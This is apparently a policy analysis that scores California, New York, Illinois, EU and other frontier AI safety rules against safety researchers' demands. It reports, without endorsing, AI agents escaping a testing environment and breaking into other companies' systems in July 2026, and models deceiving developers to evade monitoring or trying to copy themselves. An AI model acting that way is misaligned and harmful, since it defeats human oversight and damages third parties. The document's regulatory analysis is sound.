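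Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Center for AI Safety backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as did some AI researchers, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whom Newsom later chose to help lead his expert group. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the bill would have stifled innovation and endangered the state's position as the industry's global hub (CalChamber, 2024). The bill had passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

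### The veto and the expert group

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for an AI catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted". He also accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

His main objection was to the bill's scope. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, more specialised models might be just as dangerous. He complained that the bill ignored how people used a model, and would apply the same strict standards whether a large model was making critical decisions with sensitive data or performing "the most basic functions". He also wanted any law to rest on empirical evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

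Safety researchers have a fairly good answer to the complaint about use. The same general-purpose model can draft an email and help someone design a pathogen, so its developer can't make it safe by considering only its harmless uses. The argument about smaller models is better, but it supports widening the bill or changing the threshold, and Newsom did not ask legislators to do either.

Newsom's objection to the scope of SB 1047 is also hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same 10^26 threshold and focuses even more on big companies, since its main duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A crude threshold arguably matters less in a law that mostly requires disclosure, because a company covered by mistake loses less. That is a reasonable defence of SB 53, but it implies that the strictness of SB 1047 was at least as much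 of a problem for Newsom as its scope. His veto letter alone cannot establish whether lobbying explains the veto.

In the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the groups that had campaigned for the bill called the veto a setback for responsible AI development worldwide. On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their work became *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025.

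The report recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders be able to assess models without fear of being sued, and that employees be protected when they report dangers. It also recommended a system for reporting harmful incidents, and thresholds that legislators could update and that did not depend on compute alone. These proposals overlap a good deal with the less contested demands. The report did not endorse any bill, and it contains nothing like SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

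### What SB 53 kept, dropped and added

In its findings in SB 53, the legislature praises the expert group for recommending "sound principles". Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also credits the group's work, and notes that earlier proposals would have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI systems. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the text of SB 53 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025).

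| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with annual revenue above $500 million |
| Safety document | A protocol capable of meeting a duty of reasonable care | A framework describing the company's approach to ten topics |
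| Dangerous models | No release or internal use at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Third-party audit | Every year from 2026 | Disclosure of how far outsiders took part in assessments |
| Security of model weights | Reasonable protections before training | A description of the company's practices |
| Internal use | Covered by the ban, except for training and evaluation | Summaries of risk assessments sent to the state, normally every three months |
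| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees responsible for the risk of serious incidents |
| Full shutdown | Developers must be able to do it | Dropped |
| Computing providers | Must check the identity of large customers | Dropped |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

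Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) correctly calls SB 1047 a "stricter version" of the new law, SB 53, but understates the difference. SB 1047 would have required companies to take reasonable care and left courts to decide whether they had, whereas SB 53 requires them to write down what care they take, publish it and stick to it. The legislature seems to have understood this, since its findings declare that the aim is more transparency, and that "collective safety will depend in part on" developers taking due care, which the Act itself doesn't require.

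SB 53 did add a requirement that every frontier developer, including those below the revenue threshold, publish a basic report when it releases a new model. Large developers must also include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their frameworks, which gives the Attorney General clear grounds to sue a company that exaggerates its precautions. The public can also report incidents. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. This partly follows the expert group's advice on thresholds, although the department can only recommend changes.

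The duty to report incidents is much narrower than it sounds. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm, where a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage;
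- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of California's most powerful model, the company therefore wouldn't have to report the theft as a critical safety incident unless someone got hurt. SB 1047 would have required a report if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into other companies' systems. Without an injury or enormous damage, only the fourth category could apply to that incident, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The agents' behaviour would have fitted SB 1047's definition more easily, because that covered models acting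 on their own in ways that raised the risk of a critical harm.

SB 53 also protects fewer whistleblowers. It covers only employees whose job includes managing the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer outside that group who discovers a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Employees the Act covers get strong protection. They can report a specific and substantial danger even if the company has broken no law, which closes the gap that worried the expert group. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed that person anyway. The Act protects reports to the Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to the press, so it falls short of the "right to warn" the public that employees of frontier companies called for in 2024.

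The penalties are small, since a fine of $1 million is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of a company large enough to have the main duties. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the penalty section mentions only large developers. A start-up with rich investors and little revenue could train a model above the threshold without publishing a safety framework, and the state couldn't fine it under this section for hiding an incident.

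Two of the three groups behind the statement on SB 1047's veto, Economic Security California Action and Encode, were among the sponsors of SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025), almost the same margin as for SB 1047. The legislature had been willing to pass that stricter bill, but the governor vetoed it.

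### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, that version prohibited companies from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Which developers it covered depended on the cost of computing power, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* reports that it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Developers would have had to implement a safety protocol with protections against misuse, and the Attorney General could have read the unredacted version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) also lists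 an annual independent audit among the requirements.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law, according to Davis Polk. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that she signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaces the original article with one that is mostly the same as SB 53. The new article does not ban deploying a dangerous model or require an audit, and its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones. When Newsom signed SB 53, he described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, and New York has largely used it as one. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' required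 frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

They are nearly so. New York requires a company to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California only asks how it "approaches" them. That could help the state reject a vague framework. Some of New York's other rules are clearly tougher:

- companies have 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, although the definition of an incident is the same;
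- a company that wants to report on its internal use less often than every three months needs a state office to agree, whereas in California it can set another reasonable schedule itself;
- a repeat violation can cost $3 million;
- a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law, charge large developers for its costs and have the power to make rules.

The last of these, New York's new office, may matter most. California's reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which has many other duties. New York is creating an office for this law alone, inside a department that already supervises banks and insurers. The score doesn't measure this difference, and the new office's rules could make the law more demanding than its text.

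The RAISE Act scores two points less than SB 53 because it has no whistleblower section. New York's general labour law protects some employees who report dangers to the public, but the Act adds nothing to those protections.

New York's law also requires large frontier developers to register. From 2027, none may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a current disclosure statement and paid its share of the office's costs. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. Officials cannot refuse it on the grounds that a model is dangerous, so the requirement is registration rather than licensing and earns no marks under the ninth demand.

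### Illinois and the annual audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Act's annual audit as a significant step beyond the California and New York laws, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats it as the most important difference between the three. Nearly everything else in the Act comes from the other two laws, including New York's 72-hour deadline, fines and filing requirement. A company that doesn't file in Illinois can be fined $1,000 a day on top of the fees it owes.

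From 1 January 2028, each large developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's section on frameworks and transparency. A company that first qualifies after that date has 90 days to do so. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The company must give the auditor unredacted access to all the materials it reasonably needs, but can require it to read them on the premises and take no copies. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

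These are good rules for keeping an auditor honest, but the auditor checks the company's conduct against its own framework and doesn't have to test the model. A company that promises very little can therefore pass by keeping those few promises. Respondents to the 2023 survey were rating third-party audits of models, so the Illinois audit covers only part of what they had in mind. The Illinois requirement still scores a 2 because the definition used here counts an audit of a developer's practices, and a company that skips the audit faces a fine.

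Officials also see less than they would have under SB 1047, which gave California's Attorney General the unredacted audit report on request. Illinois entitles its officials to a redacted report, and the company makes the redactions, which it has to describe and justify. An official who suspected that the company had redacted something important would need another way to get it.

The other weak point is whistleblower protection. Illinois copied California's rule against retaliation but left out the parts about court orders, legal fees and the burden of proof. Retaliation isn't on the Act's list of violations that carry a fine, and the Act creates no new right to sue. Employees will therefore have to rely on the state's older Whistleblower Act, which the new law leaves intact. I give Illinois a generous 2 on this demand because that older law lets employees go to court.

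So far Illinois is the only state that requires audits of frontier developers, and audits are only useful if there are competent auditors to do them. DLA Piper (2026) notes that a draft federal bill would have the government license "independent verification organizations" as auditors, and that Virginia has told its officials to study the idea.

Two California bills deal with outside checks on AI. The 2025 version of Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 has the Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, and gives developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The 2025 version of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which also takes complaints about them. Neither version requires a frontier developer to hire an auditor.

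*Frontier AI Auditing* warns about bargains like the one in SB 813, because certifiers might compete for customers by being lenient. The register in AB 1405 carries less risk but also offers less benefit, because it can expose a dishonest auditor without making audits any more thorough.

### One point or two for following your own framework

All three laws require large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and punish those that violate their own frameworks. The scoring rule gives this a 1. Most of the marks below depend on that decision, so it is worth testing on an example.

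Suppose a company promises in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and that it will hold back any model that gives novices substantial help. If it then releases a model without the tests, California's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million. Nobody could have done so in 2024, when such frameworks were voluntary. This case seems to merit a 2, because the company has failed to meet a requirement that an outside body can enforce.

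Suppose instead that in March the company rewrites its framework to say that it will use outside experts "where appropriate". It publishes the new version within 30 days with a justification, perhaps that outside tests have become too slow for its release schedule. In April it releases the same model without the tests. As long as the company follows its new framework and describes it honestly, it has complied with SB 53, so there is nothing to enforce even though the danger is the same.

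A company cannot excuse itself from the deadline for incident reports by editing its own document. If it announced that it would take 60 days instead of 15, it would be breaking the law. I think the right test of whether a duty deserves a 2 is whether the company can excuse itself in this way.

A legally required framework does have real advantages over a voluntary promise. Weakening it in public is embarrassing, and the company has to give a reason that journalists, employees and rivals will read. The framework also binds the company until the company changes it, so skipping a test the night before a release would create a legal problem. And a framework that left out a required topic wouldn't comply. A finer scale might give 1.5 for these advantages.

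But SB 53 asks companies to describe how they use third parties to assess risk, and a Californian company could write that it uses none. If a duty to follow that description earned a 2, as a full requirement does, California would get the same mark for third-party audit as Illinois. The mark therefore stays at 1. Giving a 2 instead would raise SB 53 by six points to 16, the RAISE Act by six to 14 and SB 315 by five to 16.

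### The scores

Section numbers for SB 53 refer to California's Business and Professions Code unless marked otherwise. Those for the RAISE Act refer to New York's General Business Law, and those for SB 315 to the Illinois Act itself.

| Demand | SB 53 | RAISE Act (final) | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment before deployment | 1: 22757.12(a)(4), (c)(2) | 1: 1421(1)(d), (3)(b) | 1: 10(a)(4), (c)(2) |
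| 2. Tests for dangerous capabilities | 1: 22757.12(a)(2) | 1: 1421(1)(b) | 1: 10(a)(2) |
| 3. Third-party audit | 1: 22757.12(a)(5), (c)(2)(C) | 1: 1421(1)(e), (3)(b)(iii) | 2: 10(d), 25(a) |
| 4. Safety restrictions on how models are used | 1: 22757.12(a)(3), (c)(1)(G) | 1: 1421(1)(c), (3)(a)(vii) | 1: 10(a)(3), (c)(1)(G) |
| 5. Incident reporting | 2: 22757.13(c), 22757.15 | 2: 1422(3), 1427 | 2: 15(c), 25(a) |
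| 6. Security of model weights | 1: 22757.12(a)(7) | 1: 1421(1)(g) | 1: 10(a)(7) |
| 7. Whistleblower protection | 2: Labor Code 1107.1 | 0 | 2: 20 |
| 8. Coverage of internal use before release | 1: 22757.12(a)(10), (d) | 1: 1421(1)(j), 1422(2) | 1: 10(a)(10), (e) |
| 9. Public power to license or halt a model | 0 | 0 (1428 requires only a filing) | 0 (18 requires only a filing) |
| 10. Agreed limits on the pace or kind of development | 0 | 0 | 0 |
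| Total | 10 | 8 | 11 |

Without the two contested demands, the laws still score 10, 8 and 11, now out of a possible 16. Legislators' refusal to require a pause or a licence therefore explains only part of the gap between researchers' advice and state law. Risk assessment and tests for dangerous capabilities are among the least contested demands, yet no state requires either to meet a standard written by anyone other than the company.

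SB 1047 would have earned a 2 on each of the first eight demands, for a total of 16. A court order against a model that posed an unreasonable risk could count as a power to halt it, which would bring the total to 18. SB 53 scores six to eight points lower, and that gap roughly measures what California gave up to get the governor's signature. It may overstate the loss in practice, since nobody knows how boldly an Attorney General would have used the open-ended "unreasonable risk" standard.

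The small differences in score between the three laws that passed mean little. New York scores lowest because its law has no whistleblower section, but it may end up with the most capable regulator. Illinois scores highest because it requires an audit, but that requirement doesn't start until 2028. The Illinois law's requirement that companies have a framework starts on the same day, so throughout 2027 California and New York will require more of companies on that point.

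### What enforcement can look like so far

As of early December 2026, only SB 53 of the three laws has its main duties in force. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day Illinois starts requiring companies to file disclosure statements.

Even in California, outsiders have little information with which to check whether companies comply. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and reports from whistleblowers are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must publish one on whistleblowers, but both will contain only anonymised totals. Only the Attorney General can sue for the Act's civil penalties, so a campaign group that catches a company ignoring its framework can complain but can't sue it for that.

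A company's published framework is the easiest part of the law for outsiders to check. They can compare it with what the company reports when it releases a model, and notice if a promised test is missing. They can't see whether the company did the test properly, or what happened inside the company before the release. To find that out, California depends on employees to report problems, and on an Attorney General who can tell from a technical complaint whether a company has broken its commitments.

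## Checking the European Union's rules and those of other countries

The European Union's rules come closer to what safety researchers favour than those of any American state. On the ten demands, its AI Act and accompanying code of practice score 16 out of 20, five more than the Illinois law. American states mostly require frontier developers to publish their own safety rules and follow them, whereas the EU requires developers to assess and reduce risks and can order a model off the European market. South Korea and China score 6 each, and Britain scores 0.

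### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties for model developers apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models at least as capable as the most advanced ones. Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations qualifies. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the European Commission can also designate other models, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. This power partly answers the California governor's objection about small, specialised models, but it covers only general-purpose ones.

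The Act also defines risk more broadly than California's SB 53, which measures risk in deaths, serious injuries and dollars. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. The harm can be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

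Article 55 gives developers of these models four duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on with an adequate level of cybersecurity.

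These duties are binding but vague. A developer can't tell from Article 55 how many tests are enough or which thieves its security should be able to stop. The Code of Practice is meant to answer these questions.

### How the Code fills in the details

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten safety and security commitments. A company that signs up writes a safety framework and fully assesses each model before releasing it. It must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for other risks.

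The company then tests the model, works out how each harm might come about, and estimates how likely and how severe it would be. It compares the results with risk tiers it has already defined, mostly by what a model can do. If the risk is too high, the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again. It may not continue developing, releasing or using the model until the risk is acceptable. Finally, it sends the AI Office a report explaining its decision. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves.

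Suppose a company decides not to release any model that gives novices substantial help with biological weapons, and its latest model falls just short of that threshold in tests. A company covered by SB 53 could release the model if its framework allowed this. A signatory to the Code would have to leave a safety margin, because its testers may have missed some of what the model can do. Its tests would also have to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could.

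The company still decides where to set the tiers. The Code requires them to be measurable and at least one to be higher than anything the model has reached, but it doesn't specify how much help with a biological weapon is too much. American laws also leave this decision to companies, but in the EU the AI Office can reject a company's reasoning, because the Act requires the company to mitigate the risk whatever its framework says.

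### The thirteen drafters

*First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2024) lists the thirteen independent experts the Commission appointed to lead the drafting. Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Rishi Bommasani and Céline Castets-Renard handled transparency and copyright. The other nine wrote the safety chapter: Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake, Marta Ziosi, Daniel Privitera, Anka Reuel, Alexander Zacherl, Nitarshan Rajkumar and Markus Anderljung.

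At least four of the nine are safety researchers in the sense used here. Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Privitera was one of its lead writers. Anderljung was the first author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. Rajkumar helped set up Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. Ziosi and Reuel, who study AI governance at universities, arguably qualify too. Schaake is a former member of the European Parliament.

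Safety researchers therefore had an unusually direct part in writing these rules, but the drafters were only working out the details of duties that legislators had already agreed, with the Act as their main guide. They also had to consider comments from about 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, campaign groups and national governments. Anderljung's paper had discussed licensing, but the Act gave the drafters no power to require licences.

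### How the text changed

The experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. The second draft included some preliminary performance indicators, which were specific ways for a company to show that it was keeping a commitment. The third draft removed them and gave companies more room to choose their methods, according to LexisNexis (2025). The number of safety and security commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text, partly because the drafters merged some of them.

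The Code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", perhaps by the AI Office itself, but asked readers when such testing might be unnecessary or counterproductive. The third draft committed companies to getting an outside assessment unless the model was sufficiently safe. The final text requires outside evaluators for every model, with two exceptions. A company doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been assessed or was on the market before the Code appeared. It can also go ahead without them if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

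The first exception applies only if the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks aren't meaningfully higher than the older model's, so it won't usually cover a big new model. It could cover a long series of small upgrades. How often the second exception applies depends on how many good evaluators exist, and there are currently few.

The final text also narrows the role of outsiders, requiring them only to evaluate a company's models. The first draft suggested that they might review the company's safety framework and the evidence behind its decisions too. The final requirement is almost the reverse of the Illinois audit, which covers a company's conduct but not its models.

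The list of risks that companies must always consider shrank from six in the first draft to four in the final text, losing large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate AI research. The final text still treats automated research as a possible source of danger, particularly loss of control. Discrimination appears only among examples that companies should draw on when they look for further risks, so a company can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. AI ethics scholars have good reason to see this as a loss. But three of the four remaining risks are central concerns of safety researchers, so narrowing the list brought the Code closer to their priorities.

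The security rules became much more specific. The first draft called for companies to describe their protections but didn't specify which standards should apply. The third draft referred to a scale of five security levels from RAND, an American research institute, and required at least the third. The final text doesn't require a numbered level, but companies must be able to resist roughly the kind of attacker that RAND's third level is meant to stop, which is a group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. Companies must also guard against their own staff and against models that try to copy themselves. They should keep a register of every place where model weights are stored, or achieve the same result in another way.

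Experts in the 2023 survey supported security that would eventually match an intelligence agency's, but the Code doesn't clearly require it. A company must plan for any attacker it expects, which could include a foreign government, but at minimum it need only plan for criminals and other private groups. A model is exempt from the security rules if it is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

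Other parts of the Code changed in both directions between the first draft and the final text.

| Subject | First draft | Final text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Stricter |
| Releasing a model despite the risk | A cost-benefit analysis could justify it | Not allowed unless the risk is acceptable | Stricter |
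| Safety report to the AI Office | Before release | By the day of release, or up to 15 business days later with permission | Looser |
| Publication | Frameworks and reports, with redactions | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce risk | Looser |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment to protect them | An example of a healthy company culture | Looser |

### Complaints from campaigners and companies

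Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that investigate lobbying, alleged in 2025 that the companies building these models had privileged access to the drafting. They said the companies could make their case to the chairs in special workshops, while most other participants had to rely on large online meetings and written comments.

The European Commission's accounts confirm that the workshops took place. Its *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that the chairs received 354 written comments on the first draft and also considered what providers had told them in "dedicated workshops". The Commission promised to share the minutes with all participants. Its *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) reports that, with one round of drafting left, the chairs planned more workshops for civil society groups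 and for businesses that build on the models.

There were reasonable grounds for giving companies better access through these meetings, though that doesn't show the companies used it harmlessly. The providers have to carry out the commitments, and they know things about their models that nobody else does. The Act itself also lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up codes, and gives campaign groups and academics only a supporting role.

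Companies complained that the Code was too strict. *EU AI Act unpacked #19*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, found that the first draft introduced obligations that weren't in the Act. In July 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, made a similar objection to the final text and announced that Meta wouldn't sign it.

The companies had a point about outside evaluation. Article 55 requires developers to test their models but doesn't say that outsiders must do it. The Act's preamble mentions independent testing only as an option, while the Code makes it the normal practice. The complaint is weaker for most of the Code's other requirements, because duties in the Act such as providing "adequate" cybersecurity mean little until somebody decides what is adequate. Signing the Code is also voluntary.

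The texts alone don't show who persuaded the drafters. Successful company lobbying would explain why the Code lost its performance indicators, gained a later deadline for safety reports and reduced the duty to publish, but not why it set incident deadlines and dropped the cost-benefit exception. Some of the looser wording may also have come from experience or from a wish to keep the Code usable as the science changes. There is good evidence that companies had privileged access, but not that they stripped the Code of its substance. The requirement for outside evaluation, which companies had the most reason to call an addition to the Act, is firmer in the final Code than in the first draft.

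Feasibility may have played a part. Miles Brundage, formerly a senior policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that large companies could mostly meet the strictest requirements, though he had other concerns.

### The score

Companies can opt out of the Code by not signing it, so a demand scores 2 only if the Act itself imposes the duty, and generally 1 if the duty depends on the Code.

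| Demand | Mark | AI Act | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Risk assessment before deployment | 2 | Article 55(1)(b) | Measure 1.2 |
| 2. Tests for dangerous capabilities | 2 | Article 55(1)(a) | Measure 3.2 |
| 3. Third-party audit | 1 | No duty | Appendix 3.5 |
| 4. Safety restrictions on how models are used | 2 | Article 55(1)(b) | Measure 5.1 |
| 5. Incident reporting | 2 | Article 55(1)(c) | Measure 9.3 |
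| 6. Security of model weights | 2 | Article 55(1)(d) | Commitment 6, Appendix 4 |
| 7. Whistleblower protection | 2 | Article 87 | Measure 8.3 |
| 8. Coverage of internal use before release | 1 | Article 55(1)(b), in part | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 |
| 9. Public power to license or halt a model | 2 | Article 93 | None |
| 10. Agreed limits on the pace or kind of development | 0 | None | None |
| Total | 16 | | |

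Without the two contested demands, the total is 14 out of 16. If the Code's commitments counted as binding on the companies that signed it, the third and eighth demands would each score 2 and the total would rise to 18.

The mark for whistleblower protection is based on Article 87, which applies the EU's general whistleblower law to people who report breaches of the AI Act. This may not cover an employee who reports something dangerous but legal, but the gap is probably small because a company that ignores a systemic risk is likely to be breaching Article 55.

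Internal use scores only 1 because the Act mainly covers models that companies place on the European market. Developers of those models must consider risks that arise during development. However, the preamble exempts a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. A company might therefore avoid the rules altogether by keeping its most powerful model in-house to automate its research, which is one of the situations that worries safety researchers most.

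The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models, including a cyberattack, even if it injures no one. This rule fits the OpenAI incident of July 2026 better than SB 53's definitions do. If the agents ran on a model that OpenAI had never released, lawyers could still argue about whether the Act applied.

The EU's power to halt a model, which scored 2, is also limited. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in Europe, but it can't stop the company from training the model in California or selling it in Asia. Still, Europe is a large market, and no American state has even this power.

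### Who signed, and what the Commission has done

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. The list doesn't include Meta or the leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Many of the 21 don't make models powerful enough for the safety chapter to apply.

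Meta's refusal to sign the EU's Code of Practice has a limited effect. If its models are above the threshold, Meta has the same four duties under Article 55 as the companies that signed, and faces the same fines. It avoids the code's commitment to use outside evaluators, but it has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) notes that models already on the market when the duties began have until 2027 to comply. This extra time matters little at the frontier, where developers have since released more capable models.

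The AI Office began by sending its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks about compliance.

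Each request must set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can do its own evaluation of the model. These requests are the only publicly known enforcement to date, so it is too early to tell whether the Commission would take a popular model off the market. Because its evaluation unit is so small, the AI Office will have to choose carefully which models it examines.

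### South Korea, China and Britain

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in 2025 that the Code's safety chapter might shape what the rest of the world expects of frontier developers. The chapter hasn't yet had much visible effect on binding rules outside the EU.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is the closest of the three to the EU's approach. If a system was trained with at least 10^26 operations and meets certain other conditions, its developer must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life. The developer must also have a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and send the results to the science ministry, which can order a company to correct a violation. The law scores 2 for risk assessment, 2 for safety restrictions, and 1 each for incident reporting and internal use, for a total of 6. It doesn't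 explicitly require tests for dangerous capabilities or outside audits. The maximum fine for ignoring a correction order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

China also scores 6, but for very different reasons. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require companies whose public services could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Because officials can delay a launch, this works much like a licence, and China gets a 2 for public power to license or halt a model. It gets another 2 for assessment before deployment and 2 for restrictions on use, because companies must block illegal content and act against users who break the law. But the assessments focus largely on political and other prohibited content, and the measures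 don't cover models that companies keep in-house. A safety framework that Chinese officials published in 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons of mass destruction, but it is voluntary. China's score therefore overstates how closely its rules match what safety researchers want.

Britain scores 0 because it has no law written for frontier developers. Its AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) tests leading models before release, but only with the companies' agreement, and it cannot block a release. Before winning the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not yet turned them into law. General employment law protects some workers who report dangers, but, as with New York, this does not count towards the score. The score understates what Britain does in practice, since its institute probably knows more about testing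 frontier models than most regulators with legal powers over them.

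## Checking federal action in the United States

The United States still has no federal law written for frontier developers. Since 2023, presidents have relied on executive orders, one emergency restriction and a voluntary accord, while Congress has debated bills without passing any. As introduced, the leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would score 15 out of 20 on the ten demands, one point less than the EU's rules. Four of the bill's 15 points depend on standards that a new federal office would have to write. The voluntary accord, which six companies signed in September 2026, scores 1, and no authority can enforce it.

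### Executive orders and the fight over state laws

Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to describe the training to the government, explain how they protected the model's weights, and hand over their safety test results. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The order set no standard for the tests and gave officials no power to stop a release, so it would have scored 1 on both dangerous-capability tests and security of weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

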